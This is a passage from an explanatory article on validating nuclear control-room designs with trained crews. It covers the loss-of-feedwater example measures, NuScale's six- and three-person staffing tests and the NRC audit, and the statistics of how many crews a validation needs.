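- *Expert judgement* comes from people who know the work.

Engineers can't calculate how much workload is too much the way they can calculate how much water a reactor needs, so workload criteria tend to depend on comparisons or judgement. The value of a benchmark depends on the quality of the plant it comes from.

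The team also decides beforehand which measures are pass/fail and which are diagnostic. Pass/fail measures determine whether the design is validated, while diagnostic measures help explain what happened.

### A loss of feedwater

O'Hara and colleagues list measures for a loss of feedwater at a boiling water reactor, where feedwater goes straight into the reactor vessel and boils there, so there are no steam generators. In the scenario, all the feedwater pumps stop while the reactor is producing power. The crew has to bring the plant to a hot shutdown while keeping the fuel covered with water.

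Two backup systems, one much larger than the other, should start automatically as the water level falls. The crew checks that both are running, restores the normal water level, and then turns off the larger one. It also starts cooling the pool of water that absorbs steam from the reactor. To make the scenario harder, suppose that the larger system does not start automatically. The table adapts the published measures to this scenario, with invented criteria.

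| Level | Measure | Source | Criterion | Basis | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | Lowest water level in the reactor | Simulator record | The fuel stays covered | Requirement | Pass/fail |
| Plant | Highest temperature of the pool | Simulator record | 50°C or less | Requirement | Pass/fail |
| Main task | Time until an operator starts the large pump by hand | Log of control actions | 5 minutes or less | Requirement | Pass/fail |
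| Interface task | Screens opened before finding the pump's status | Log of displays | 3 or fewer | Expert judgement | Diagnostic |
| Situation awareness | Time until someone notices that the pump has not started | Observers and video | 2 minutes or less | Expert judgement | Diagnostic |
| Workload | Average Task Load Index rating, from 0 to 100 | Questionnaire | 55 or less, the rating at an existing plant | Benchmark | Diagnostic |
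| Physical fit | Whether operators can see the water level while using the pump control | Video and interviews | All of them can | Expert judgement | Diagnostic |

Suppose two crews go through this scenario. In both cases the smaller backup system keeps the fuel covered, the water falls to the same lowest level, and the pool reaches 46°C. The first crew notices the stopped pump after 1 minute, starts it after 2 minutes, and rates its workload at 45.

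The second crew opens nine screens before anyone finds the pump's status. The crew notices the problem after 4 minutes and starts the pump after 4 minutes 50 seconds. Meanwhile, the supervisor answers alarms and reads out the water level because the operators have no time to, so nobody oversees the response. The crew rates its workload at 80.

Both crews pass with identical plant measures, but the second crew had only 10 seconds to spare, which one phone call could have used up. If the smaller system had also needed attention, the crew might not have managed. A team that looked only at the plant measures would have no reason to change the screens.

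Under the NRC criteria, the second crew's poor diagnostic results still count as human engineering discrepancies, but only discrepancies from pass/fail measures must be resolved before the design is acceptable. The company proposes which measures are pass/fail and which are diagnostic. If every workload measure is diagnostic, a design can pass even though its crews are struggling, unless the reviewers object to the classification or to how the company handles the discrepancies afterwards.

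### Which crew gets which scenario

Crews improve with practice, even after thorough training, and one scenario may give them a clue to the next. If every crew does the scenarios in the same order, the testers can't separate these effects from the difficulty of the scenarios. O'Hara and colleagues suggest a Latin square, an arrangement in which each item appears once in every row and once in every column. For scenarios A, B and C, it looks like this:

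| Order | Crew 1 | Crew 2 | Crew 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

In a Latin square, every crew does all three scenarios, and across the three crews each scenario comes first once, second once and third once. Suppose the scenarios are equally hard, but crews take 10 minutes on the first one they do, 9 on the second and 8 on the third. If every crew worked in the order A, B, C, the average times would be 10, 9 and 8 minutes, and A would wrongly appear to be the hardest. With the Latin square, each scenario averages 9 minutes.

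The square does not balance the scenarios that come immediately before one another. B comes straight after A for two crews, but A never comes straight after B. If A teaches people to check a gauge that matters in B, the results for B will look too good. Using six crews, one for each possible order, would balance this too, but would require training twice as many people.

Many validations have more scenarios than any crew has time for, so each crew does only some of them. The team then has to give every crew a similar mix. Otherwise, as O'Hara and colleagues describe, a weak crew could get the easy scenarios and a strong crew the hard ones, and both could succeed. The design would appear to work, although the weak crew might have failed the hard scenarios.

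Assigning scenarios at random does not reliably balance difficulty when there are only a few crews. Suppose testers randomly divide three easy and three hard scenarios between two crews, with three for each. In 2 of the 20 possible divisions, or 10%, one crew gets all the easy scenarios and the other gets all the hard ones. Testers could avoid this by planning each crew's mix.

### The pilot and the test runs

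Before the real trials, the team runs a pilot to check whether the scenarios, measures and recording equipment work. The pilot should use a separate crew. O'Hara and colleagues say that if this is impossible, the pilot should at least use different scenarios, and the crew should not become too familiar with how the testers collect data.

During the trials, every crew gets the same briefing. The testers need instructions for what to do if the simulator malfunctions, and they record every departure from the plan, including their own mistakes. After each scenario, NuScale will ask the crew and the observers to fill in forms about problems with the interface, teamwork and crew size. It will also keep video in case observers disagree about what happened.

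Both testers and crews can bias the results without intending to. A tester who expects a failure may glance at the relevant panel, and operators may try harder than usual because people are watching. Some may want the design to succeed. O'Hara and colleagues recommend a double-blind test where possible, in which neither the crew nor the testers who deal with it directly know the scenario's details. A double-blind test is hard to combine with scripted phone calls, because whoever answers as an auxiliary operator has to know something about the state of the plant. NuScale instead trains its observers and test staff on the scenarios and limits what they may say to the crew.

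### Analysing the results

The analysts compare each measure with its criterion and check whether related measures agree. If operators say they understood the situation but observers saw them miss a stopped pump, the analysts have to find out why. The NRC also asks them to leave a margin, because performance in a real plant may vary more than it did in the test. For example, a time of 4 minutes 50 seconds against a 5-minute limit leaves little margin.

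Someone other than the original analysts has to verify the calculations. O'Hara and colleagues note that people tend to recheck unfavourable results more carefully than favourable ones, so an error that makes the design look good is more likely to go unnoticed. At NuScale, at least two people will independently look for patterns in the results and then review each other's findings.

If a crew performs badly, the design may be at fault, but O'Hara and colleagues give two other possible explanations. The test itself may have caused the problem, for example because the simulator responded too slowly, in which case the team corrects the method and repeats the test. Or the results may vary too much to tell whether performance is acceptable, in which case the team needs more data. Designers have an incentive to blame the simulator for bad results, which is another reason to have independent people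 make this decision.

A design fault may lie outside the screens. In the feedwater example, the second crew might have missed the stopped pump because its status was on a screen with a confusing name. But the training course might also have skipped that screen, the crew might have been too small, or the designers might have left people to monitor something that automatic equipment should have monitored. If crews do badly in several scenarios that share a feature, that feature is a good place to start looking for the cause.

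### Correcting discrepancies

The NRC expects the company to record which tasks and plant systems each discrepancy affects, whether it adds to other problems, and whether it is a sign of a wider problem. If the company decides not to correct a discrepancy, it has to record why.

The company then ranks the discrepancies by their consequences. It must correct any that could reduce the plant's safety margin below an acceptable level, including those that made a crew fail a pass/fail criterion. It should also correct those that could affect safety less severely, unless it can justify leaving them. Discrepancies that affect only the plant's output or efficiency rank lower, but the NRC still expects the company to correct them. The company may leave others uncorrected if it has a technical reason, such as recent research or a study of the trade-offs.

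Minor discrepancies can add up, so a reviewer who judges each one separately could dismiss them all and miss their combined effect. For example, suppose an operator has 2 minutes to spare on a task and a confusing screen name delays them by 40 seconds. That delay is harmless by itself. But if a slow display, an unclear alarm and a badly placed control each add another 40 seconds, the total delay is 2 minutes 40 seconds and the operator is too late.

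Designers should plan related corrections together, so that one does not undermine another. They then have to show that each correction works and has not created a new discrepancy, usually by the same method they used to find the original problem. If a reviewer found lettering that was too small, the reviewer can check the new lettering against the same guideline. If a problem appeared only when a crew was busy, designers generally have to test the correction in the simulator.

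O'Hara and colleagues accept a small, focused retest if the problem has little effect on safety and its cause is clear. They want the validation tests repeated if the problem is more serious or its cause is uncertain. Repeating the tests can be expensive, and the company may need to train new crews because the original ones now know the scenarios.

### Checking the built plant

The crews have tested a simulator, so the company still has to check that the real control room matches it. The NRC asks the company to compare the installed displays and controls, the final procedures and the training materials with the validated design, and to correct or justify any difference. The company has to evaluate separately any features that were missing from the simulator, such as displays for equipment that only this plant has. It also confirms that it has dealt with every issue in its tracking system,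 and describes how it addressed each important human action.

After an upgrade to an existing control room, operators may bring habits from the old equipment to the new, and the company should watch for this when the plant restarts. If the company installs the upgrade in stages, during several shutdowns, operators work with a mixture of old and new equipment between stages, possibly for a whole fuel cycle. The main validation covers only the finished design. The NRC asks for a separate validation of these temporary arrangements if the tasks they affect are important enough to the plant's risk.

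Owners monitor their crews from the time the plant first loads fuel and continue throughout the plant's life. The NRC does not expect owners to repeat the full validation periodically, but they do need evidence that their crews can still perform as well as the test crews did. Serious accidents are rare, so much of this evidence has to come from regular training in the plant's simulator. If crews took 3 minutes to start a pump during the validation and take 4½ minutes a few years later, the owner can look for the cause before crews exceed a 5-minute limit.

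## What have tests with trained crews found?

American rules require a licensed operator at the controls of every fueled reactor. NuScale wanted to run 12 small reactors from one control room, so it would have needed up to 12 people at the controls. The company believed that a crew of six could run the plant, and later that three could. It tested both crew sizes in a simulator, and between those tests it carried out an integrated system validation of the complete control room.

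NuScale kept many of the figures confidential. But NRC staff watched some of the trials, questioned the company about its methods and published their reasoning, so readers can follow what the crews did and how much each conclusion depends on their actions.

| | Six-person staffing test | Integrated system validation | Three-person staffing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2016 | 2018 | May 2019 |
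| Length | Two weeks | Seven weeks | Three days of trials |
| Crews | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Scenarios | 3 difficult ones, run by both crews | A broad range, each run by at least two crews | 3 new difficult ones, run by both crews |
| Average situation awareness score | 93% | 94% | 97% |

### Six operators for 12 reactors

NuScale chose a crew of six without calculating the number. It added three reactor operators to the three senior posts at existing plants (shift manager, control room supervisor and shift technical advisor) and treated the total as a goal that later work might change. It also drew on observations of a Canadian plant where one control room serves four reactors. The analyses of functions and tasks then gave no reason to change the number. This made six plausible, but nobody had yet observed six people handling problems on several reactors at once.

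In the 2016 test, two crews worked through three scenarios that NuScale had designed to produce very high workloads. One centered on the failure of several safety systems. The crew had to add water to the vessel around a reactor to prevent core damage, and the risk assessment allowed about 90 minutes for this in the worst case. Another scenario centered on disturbances affecting several reactors together, and the third on widespread automation failures (NuScale, 2021).

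The designers combined three kinds of task in each scenario, which made people choose what to do first. Primary tasks could not be ignored, and dependent tasks supported the primary ones. Independent tasks had nothing to do with the main event, so a busy supervisor could put them off.

Both crews completed every task. NRC staff watched one of the two weeks of testing and saw operators notice an unexpected rise in one reactor's power within seconds of it appearing on the display. The operators then checked other readings to confirm what was happening.

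The workload results are harder to interpret. The crews rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, and the staff compared the ratings with guidance that treats 75 to 100 as undesirable and anything above 100 as unacceptable. The Defense Department wrote those limits for a different measure, the percentage of available time that a person's tasks take up. That percentage can exceed 100, for example if someone has 12 minutes of work to do in 10 minutes. Task Load Index ratings stop at 100, so no rating could have counted as unacceptable.

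The lower limit was more useful. One participant's rating reached the undesirable range in one scenario, although the crew still completed its tasks. NuScale also looked for ratings that were high for the individual participant and investigated the causes. Several of these cases led to proposals for better displays.

The choice of participants weakens the result. All of them had held operator's licences and had worked for NuScale in some capacity, so they already knew something about the design. But they had much less training than real operators would get, which the NRC staff thought might have raised their workload. These effects would bias the result in opposite directions, and it is not possible to tell from the test which was larger.

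After the test, NuScale revised its risk assessment and concluded that operators would have less time for the two important human actions than the test had assumed. Because the company had recorded how long the crews took, the staff could compare those times with the new limits, which the crews still met. If the observers had recorded only whether each action was completed, NuScale might have had to run the scenarios again.

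### Seven weeks in the simulator

The integrated system validation had 22 participants. Nine were former licensed operators, eight had worked either at commercial plants without a licence or on naval reactors, and five had engineering degrees but no operating experience. They trained for nine weeks in the classroom and ten in the simulator. This group was a better match for the staff of a future plant than the 2016 crews. One member had taken part in the earlier test, but the NRC staff thought this was unlikely to affect the results much.

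The scenarios covered normal operation as well as faults and emergencies. *Audit Summary Report for the Regulatory Audit of NuScale Power, LLC* (Chowdhury, 2019) describes a recording of one scenario in which the crew had to abandon the control room. Before leaving, the operators tried to shut down the reactors by hand. One operator took three seconds to shut down a reactor and start its safety systems. Another reactor failed to shut down, so the crew shut it down from a backup station, then sent a field operator to the protection system's cabinets for the further steps in the procedure. NuScale imitated the backup station by turning off the simulator screens that the real one would not have.

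Across the seven weeks, crews completed nearly all their tasks. In every trial of the important human actions, they used no more than 28% of the time available. NuScale had set a limit of 75% to leave a margin. The NRC staff observed that at this speed a crew could fail an action and still have time for two more attempts, since three attempts would take 84% of the time.

The auditors pointed out that percentages can be misleading for short tasks. A crew that uses 75% of a 90-minute limit has more than 22 minutes left, but one that uses 75% of a 15-minute limit has less than 4. NuScale replied that very few tasks had such short limits. It added that those limits came from regulatory requirements, such as the time allowed for declaring an emergency, and that the plant's physical safety did not depend on them.

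The crews' workload was so low that it worried the staff, because operators who have little to do can lose track of the plant. The 2016 test could not have revealed this problem because all its scenarios were busy. The staff looked at the few tasks that crews had missed in 2018 and found that low workload had not contributed to any of them. This is reassuring about the tested scenarios but weaker evidence about a quiet night shift in a real plant.

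NuScale ranked the human engineering discrepancies as priority 1 (possible effects on safety), priority 2 (effects on the plant's performance or the operability of its equipment) or priority 3 (everything else). Some were requests for improvements. For example, operators could see only the current step of an automatic sequence and wanted the displays to show all the steps. Seeing the next steps gives a crew a better chance of noticing when the automation is about to do the wrong thing.

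When NuScale changed a display because of a problem found during validation, it tested the change in the simulator. One retest used two operators instead of five, because the other three had no reason to use the new display, and ended once the two had used it. The auditors accepted this. They also reported that NuScale had tended to change the design even where it could have justified leaving it as it was.

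The simulator had two structural columns that the real control room would not have, and they could block an operator's view of the displays. This did not trouble the NRC staff, because the columns made the operators' work harder. The auditors were more concerned that NuScale had left some plant systems out of the simulator because those systems had no controls or displays in the control room. Such a system can still change how the plant behaves, and therefore what the crew sees. According to Chowdhury, the company had to supply another document explaining why each system was missing and how its absence might have affected the tests.

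### The criterion that both crews failed

The most serious finding was that, in one scenario, both of the crews tested failed to declare an emergency at the appropriate level within the 15 minutes allowed. Crews have to make this declaration when a plant's condition crosses certain thresholds, so that outside agencies know how to respond.

NuScale's plan classed any failure of a pass/fail criterion as a priority 1 discrepancy, which the company had to resolve before the validation was complete. Instead, NuScale reclassified this one as priority 2. It argued that peculiarities of the test had contributed to the failures and that the plant had stayed safe because the operators and automatic equipment had dealt with the underlying event.

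The auditors were not satisfied at first because, although the plant had been safe this time, the crew might again fail to carry out the emergency plan as required in a worse accident. They compared the chart crews use to choose an emergency level with the safety displays and found that the displays contained everything the crews needed. Other documents in the control room could have settled any ambiguity. The auditors therefore ruled out the interface as the cause and accepted NuScale's remedy of better training.

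The comparison does not fully support this conclusion. It showed that the information was on the displays, but a busy crew also has to find and interpret it in time, as with the flow gauge in the earlier example. The auditors' conclusion did have other support, since crews had declared emergencies successfully in other scenarios and experience at existing plants suggested that training helps with this task.

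NuScale did not test the remedy. The auditors thought a retest would have little value because the crews would now know that emergency declarations mattered, and because whoever eventually owned a plant would be responsible for training. NuScale could have trained new crews without telling them about the failure, but that would have been expensive.

Chowdhury records that the auditors considered the disagreement over priorities "of little consequence" because NuScale had promised to correct every priority 1 or 2 discrepancy. But the label meant that NuScale could report no priority 1 discrepancies, and a reader who saw only that statement would not know that both crews had failed a pass/fail criterion.

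### Three operators for 12 reactors

The good results led NuScale to try a crew half the size. One senior operator served as both shift manager and control room supervisor, two other people worked as reactor operators, and there was no shift technical advisor. NuScale's *Revised Staffing Plan Validation Test Report* (2020) describes the trials, which took place in Corvallis, Oregon. On each of three days, one of the two crews ran a scenario in the morning and the other ran it in the afternoon, so the crews had little opportunity to discuss it.

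The scenarios were severe. In the first, the reactor lost cooling water, the testers made the crew's attempt to replace it fail, and the core was damaged. The second combined a serious accident on one reactor with further problems on another. In the third, something went wrong with all the reactors at once, and the crew had to shut down the affected ones by hand.

On the Task Load Index, the average rating was 18 for the supervisors, 21 for one of the reactor operator posts and 13 for the other. The highest single rating was 80, from a supervisor during the scenario that the crew could not win. Both supervisors said they had found that scenario very stressful. The average of 18 fairly describes their three days, but it does not show the moment when a supervisor was most likely to make a mistake. Even then, the crews answered the situation awareness questions well, with no score below 90%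 in any scenario.

The crews met all the pass/fail criteria. The only unfinished task was an administrative one with no time limit, which a crew had dropped to deal with a fault. The NRC staff who watched the recordings thought this was the right decision. NuScale also reports some minor errors, mostly in communication and administration, but nobody operated the wrong equipment.

The participants came from the 2018 crews. NuScale told the NRC that it had chosen them for their availability and location, without considering how well they had performed. They had another 30 hours of simulator practice, which included only 3 of the 20 events in the new scenarios.

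These crews did declare emergencies within 15 minutes, but before the trials they had attended a refresher class on the results of the 2018 validation. The class also gave them a list of actions with time limits, and they had probably heard about the earlier failure. Their success shows that crews can meet the limit after a recent reminder. Real crews will not get a reminder just before an accident, so these trials do not replace the missing retest.

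NuScale also used the three scenarios from 2016 as a rehearsal, which allowed a direct comparison between crews of three and the earlier crews of six. The smaller crews completed every timed task within its limit. Their average workload was similar to that of the larger crews, and their average situation awareness score was the same, at 93%.

The comparison shows that a well-trained crew of three could handle those scenarios, which was the question the company needed to answer. It does not show whether the other three people had made a difference, because the three-person crews had trained for much longer and the company had improved the displays and procedures since 2016. Either change could have made up for the missing people. To isolate the effect of crew size, NuScale would have had to run crews of three and six with the same training and displays.

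The staffing plan allows one of the three operators to be elsewhere on the site, but all three stayed in the control room throughout the trials, so no crew of two was tested. The NRC asked whether this mattered. NuScale says it replied that two people could begin to stabilise the plant and, in a busy event, could leave the emergency declaration until the third returned. The NRC staff agreed that the difference was not significant. The argument is plausible for the reactors, which need little from the crew, but waiting for the third operator would delay the emergency declaration, the one timed task that crews had already failed.

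Removing the technical advisor required a separate argument. NuScale listed 27 tasks that belonged to the post. The supervisor was already responsible for 17 of them, 8 concerned the emergency plan, and 2 were administrative notifications that could wait. But the purpose of the post is to provide a second opinion from someone who is not absorbed in running the plant. In a crew of three, that opinion has to come from a senior operator who is also working as a reactor operator. The NRC staff saw on the recordings that this person had enough time to help the supervisor, which was one of their reasons for accepting the change. They noted that better training for operators would not have justified it alone.

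### When the plant changes

The NRC approved the three-person crew in May 2021, but only for plants that share certain features with the one in the simulator. The safety analysis must not rely on operators in any accident the plant is designed for. A plant is allowed two important human actions, and one person must be able to recognise the need for each and carry it out from the control room. The displays must keep the features that helped the test crews, such as alarms that link directly to the right procedure.

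Some conditions concern work the crews did not have to do. They were not responsible for directing refuelling or fighting fires, and someone without a licence handled calls to outside agencies. An owner that gives the crew any of these jobs must work out the effect on their workload before using the staffing plan.

The simulator represented reactors that each produced 50 megawatts of electricity. By the time the NRC reviewed the results, NuScale was planning a 60-megawatt version. More power could change how an accident develops, and perhaps require the crew to do something that the tests had not included. The NRC staff did not know whether it would, and relied on the conditions of approval to identify any such change.

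NuScale has since changed the design again, to a six-reactor version called the US460. For this version it gave the NRC a plan for the validation, so the NRC reviewed the design before the human factors work was complete. Even for the 12-reactor design, much of what shapes a crew's performance has to wait for an owner, which must write the final procedures, create the training programme and produce its own version of the emergency chart.

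### What the crews added to the analysis

Much of the case for a small crew came from engineering analysis that could be done without a crew. According to the safety analysis, automatic equipment puts the reactor in a safe state after any accident the plant is designed for, and the reactor stays in that state for at least 72 hours without help. The risk assessment, which covered rarer events with several failures, identified only seven useful operator actions, six of them in the control room.

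The analysis also determined how much testing was enough. NuScale proposed having as few as two crews run each scenario, and the NRC staff were concerned that this would give too few chances to find problems with the design. Two crews would also be a weak basis for predicting how other crews would perform. NuScale answered that its plant needed fewer trials because it was less sensitive to human error than others.

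For actions that people might forget, NuScale cited the short list in the risk assessment. It arranged the scenarios so that all three crews would perform each of the six control room actions at least once. The test therefore covered the omissions that mattered most according to the risk assessment.

Harmful actions were a harder problem, because an operator who controls 12 reactors from one console may act on the wrong one. NuScale relied on the equipment to guard against this. To move a safety valve on reactor 6 from the console, an operator first has to turn a separate switch for that reactor. Turning the switch for reactor 9 by mistake does no harm unless the operator also moves one of that reactor's valves. If that disturbs reactor 9 enough, the protection system overrides the operator and puts the valve in its safe position.

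The staff accepted both arguments and agreed to the smaller number of trials. They saw no obvious harmful actions in the validation, but acknowledged that such mistakes were unlikely to appear in so small a sample. The main evidence about the risk of operating the wrong reactor therefore still comes from the design of the switches and the protection system.

On other questions, the crews supplied evidence that the analysts did not have. The analysts had estimated how long the important actions would take, and the crews showed that trained people could do them in less than a third of the time available. The task analysis could list the technical advisor's duties, but only a trial could show whether a senior operator who was also working the controls had time to give advice. The clearest case is the emergency declarations, where two crews failed even though the task and its time limit were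 known in advance and the information was on the displays.

The crews could not check the engineering analysis. Nobody had built a NuScale plant, so the company had no plant measurements to compare with its simulator. Instead, it checked the simulator's behaviour against expert opinion, the safety analysis and the risk assessment. If those were wrong about how quickly a reactor loses water, the simulator could be wrong in the same way, and a crew that finished with an hour to spare in the Corvallis simulator might have much less time in a real plant.

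## How much does a successful validation prove?

When a crew keeps a simulated reactor safe, the test shows only that one group of people can handle one sequence of events in one simulator. The company running the test wants to conclude that other crews will handle other events in a real plant. O'Hara and colleagues acknowledge that no test can prove this. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that experiments can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Similarly, a design can only survive attempts to show that it is inadequate, so the strength of the evidence from a pass depends on how rigorous those attempts were.

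### From the simulator to the plant

For some routine operations, engineers can compare a crew's behaviour in the simulator with behaviour in a working plant. They can't do this for accidents, so they have to argue that the test was enough like a real accident. O'Hara and colleagues break this argument into four forms of validity, adapted from Cook and Campbell's 1979 book on quasi-experiments. These are studies that apply the logic of an experiment where researchers can't fully control the conditions.

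- *System representation validity* is how well the test represents the parts of the real system that matter. The plant model and the interface need high fidelity. People and events vary, so testers also need a good sample of them, and a sample can go out of date. If the plant later hires less experienced operators, the crews in the test no longer represent the crews on shift.
- *Performance representation validity* is how well the measures capture what matters for safety. Taking a measurement can also change the behaviour. If a tester asks operators for the water level in the middle of a scenario, they may start watching a gauge they had been neglecting.
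- *Test design validity* is whether the design of the control room explains the results, as opposed to the way the testers ran the trials. If the briefing warns crews that a procedure may be misleading, they will probably check each step more carefully than they would in the plant.
- *Statistical conclusion validity* is whether the data support a prediction about future performance. Three crews who each finish just inside a time limit have met the criterion, but the next three might not.

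A serious weakness in any of these can undermine the prediction. For example, a perfect copy of the control room is little help if the crews knew which pump was going to fail.

### What a simulator leaves out

Even in a well-run test, operators in a simulator expect trouble, which affects how readily they notice a signal and how likely they think a rare event is. Quiet periods in a scenario only partly correct for this. A crew that notices a stopped pump within a minute in the simulator may take longer on a real night shift.

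Mistakes in a simulator also have no real consequences. The operator at Davis-Besse who held back from feed and bleed because of the clean-up could have followed the procedure in a simulator with nothing to clean up, because the instructor resets the plant after the session. The bias can also go the other way, since people under observation may avoid risks they would take on an ordinary shift, so testers can't assume that a simulator always makes crews look better than they are.

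Validation also mostly leaves out organisational culture. In the plant, a supervisor who shuts down a reactor may have to justify the lost output to managers the next morning. Staff may also have learned from experience whether anyone acts on the faults they report. O'Hara and colleagues acknowledge that a validation will not typically cover such influences. Byron went 22 minutes without a senior operator in the room because people left for ordinary reasons, which is unlikely to happen while observers are taking notes.

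### Two ways to be wrong

A validation team can accept a design that will perform unacceptably in the plant, which O'Hara and colleagues call a Type 1 error, or reject a design that would have been fine, a Type 2 error. A Type 1 error puts an unsafe control room into service, while a Type 2 error wastes money and time.

The terms come from statistics, where researchers start with an assumption, called the null hypothesis, and reject it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. O'Hara and colleagues want the team to start by assuming that performance is *unacceptable*. If the team assumed the opposite, a design could pass because the test was too weak to reveal its problems.

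Suppose a design is so poor that 20% of crews would fail a scenario. The chance that three crews all pass is 0.8³, or about 51%, so a team that presumed the design acceptable until a crew failed would approve it about half the time. With 15 crews the chance would fall to 3.5%, so a company could improve its chance of approval by testing fewer crews. Unreliable measures and inconsistent instructions could also help the company, because they make a real problem harder to distinguish from noise. If the team instead presumes the design unacceptable, poor evidence leaves it unapproved, and the company has a reason to run a better test.

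The team also has to look at the whole range of performance, not just the average. If two crews start a pump after 1 minute and a third takes 7, the average of 3 minutes is within a 5-minute limit, even though the third crew missed it.

### How many crews are enough?

A standard calculation shows how little a few successes can establish. Suppose every crew has the same probability *p* of failing a scenario, and one crew's result tells you nothing about another's. The probability that *n* crews all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

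(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Crews tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

The true failure rate may be far below the 63% bound. Three successes can't rule out a rate that high, because at that rate three crews in a row would still pass about one time in 20.

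Real validations are at the top of this table. NuScale used three crews, and in some scenarios only two. NEA's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), the proceedings of a 2015 expert workshop, includes a similar case from Korea. In December 2014, three crews tested the control room for the Shin Hanul 1 and 2 reactors. Each crew spent a week on seven scenarios, which lasted one to two hours each. The team did not have time to include every safety-related operator action, so it considered separate walkthroughs for some of the rest.

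This does not count as 21 trials, which would bring the bound down to 13%, because the formula requires independent trials. Several runs by one crew are not independent, since the same people bring the same training, habits and misunderstandings to each run. Suppose 10% of crews always misread a certain display and fail, while the other 90% always read it correctly and pass. A single crew that runs the scenario 59 times then has a 90% chance of passing every time. If 59 different crews run it once each, the chance that all of them pass is only 0.2%. Repeated runs are still useful for finding out how much one crew varies, which O'Hara and colleagues also consider important.

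A large data set can hide this problem. Sweden's nuclear regulator was considering a statistical method that Martin Castor had used in 2009 to study simulated air combat. According to NEA, his data covered 308 engagements with four pilots each, or 1,232 cases, but only 37 different pilots took part.

The calculation also assumes that the crews are a random sample. Nathan Lau of Virginia Tech, who wrote a paper for the workshop, says this is rarely strictly true and that crews are always in demand for other work. Sampling is also a problem for scenarios. Even if 59 crews passed one scenario, the bound would apply only to that scenario, and Lau knew of no formal method for calculating what share of all possible events a set of scenarios covers.

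Testers can learn more from a few crews by measuring how well they do than by counting passes. Suppose three crews start a pump after 3, 4 and 5 minutes, with 20 minutes available. If crews' times follow a bell curve, testers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of crews would finish within about 12 minutes. If they only counted passes, they would need 59 crews to be equally confident about the 20-minute limit. This is a good reason to value the wide margins in NuScale's tests. However, the bell curve is a strong assumption to base on three results. A crew that misunderstands the accident may do the opposite of what the plant needs, as the operators at Three Mile Island did, rather than respond a little more slowly than the others.

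Another way to get more data is to test people who are easier to recruit. *Novices as models of expert operators* summarises experiments at an NRC test facility that put comparable mental demands on students and expert operators, using a method intended to be "equal but different". The researchers conclude that students can help identify workload-related safety concerns, which could be useful during design. But a student who is as busy as an operator will not necessarily diagnose a fault in the same way, so these tests do little to reduce the number of trained crews needed for a final validation.

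### Fifteen users for a medical device

Testing many people is easier for medical devices, which often have one user at a time. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) generally recommends at least 15 participants for the final test, called "human factors validation". It recommends at least 15 from each group if a device has distinct groups of users, such as nurses and patients at home. NuScale's 22 participants would have met the recommendation for one group, but they made up only three crews.

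The FDA's figure of 15 participants comes from research on how many people it takes to find problems. The FDA cites a 2003 experiment in which Laura Faulkner had 60 people use a piece of software, then drew random groups from the results. Some groups of 5 found nearly all the known problems, but others found only 55%. Groups of 15 found at least 90%, and 97% on average. These percentages apply to problems that showed up among 60 people using one program, so they may not carry over to a rare mistake with a different device. If 10% of users would make a certain mistake, a group of 15 has a 79% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance falls to 14% if only 1% of users would make it.

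The FDA does not treat 15 participants as a statistical guarantee. It says manufacturers should base the sample size on their earlier analyses, and that some devices may need more participants. It sets no acceptable failure rate. Participants perform every critical task, meaning one in which an error could cause serious harm, and the manufacturer investigates the cause of each error. Any error that could cause serious harm should be one that a better design could not prevent or make less likely. A single mistake by one participant can therefore require a change. Observers also record "close calls", in which a user makes a dangerous error but corrects it in time.

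Some of the FDA's recommendations are stricter than what happened in the NuScale validation. A manufacturer that responds to an error on a critical task with more training has to supply data showing that the training works. NuScale's auditors accepted better training, without a retest, as the remedy for the late emergency declarations. The FDA also recommends a gap between training and testing, because people forget what they have learned. An hour may be enough for some devices, while others need a day or more. NuScale's three-person crews had a refresher on emergency declarations before their trials.

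This doesn't make the medical test better overall. A patient using an injector faces far fewer possible events than a crew running 12 reactors, so 15 people can cover most of the important tasks.

The 2016 guidance is still the FDA's final version, although its recommendations are not legally binding. The agency has also drafted guidance on human factors information in applications to complement the 2016 document. According to *What is an appropriate sample size?*, other regulators that rely on the international standard IEC 62366 don't specify a sample size, but they expect manufacturers to meet the prevailing standard of care.

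### Is a validation an experiment?

In *On system validity, quasi-experiments, and safety*, Fuld (2007) criticised the approach of O'Hara and colleagues on both experimental theory and engineering practice. He concluded that a model based on quasi-experiments might not suit industry as a general way to validate systems.

Robert Fuld, representing the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, proposed an alternative in a talk at the 2015 workshop. He distinguished verification, which determines whether something is true and can be completed, from validation, which assesses whether a system is strong enough and can never be completed. Failing a safety criterion proves that the current design is not yet adequate, but passing provides little information because the design may still fail some day. In Fuld's view, repeating successful trials therefore adds little confidence, and most confidence has to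 come from careful development before the final test.

A hypothetical example supports his point. Suppose a design is either sound, so that 1% of crews fail, or flawed, so that 20% fail. If earlier work leaves a 50% chance that the design is flawed, three successful crews reduce that chance to about 35%. If earlier work has already reduced it to 5%, three successes bring it down to 2.7%. Most of the difference between 35% and 2.7% comes from the earlier work. Some experts at the workshop thought this kind of calculation, called Bayesian inference, might suit validation better than the usual statistics. Its weakness is that the starting figure depends on someone's judgement of the earlier evidence.

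Fuld and O'Hara's group agree that no test can prove a design safe, but they disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Workshop participants compared Fuld's approach to the presumption of innocence, since someone has to show that the design fails. Under O'Hara's, the company has to show that the design is acceptable. Neither rule works well if a team applies it mechanically to three crews. The team would reject practically every design under O'Hara's rule if it only counted passes, and under Fuld's it would accept about half of the designs that defeat one crew in five.

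Fuld's approach is more demanding than this comparison suggests, because he attached conditions to it. Designers have to prepare thoroughly and correct problems as they go, and the scenarios have to challenge the system rigorously. The pass/fail criteria should be few, objective and conservative, and someone independent should set and confirm them. He also asked people to accept the simulator's model of the plant's safety limits. That is a large assumption for a new design such as NuScale's, which had no operating plant to check the simulator against.

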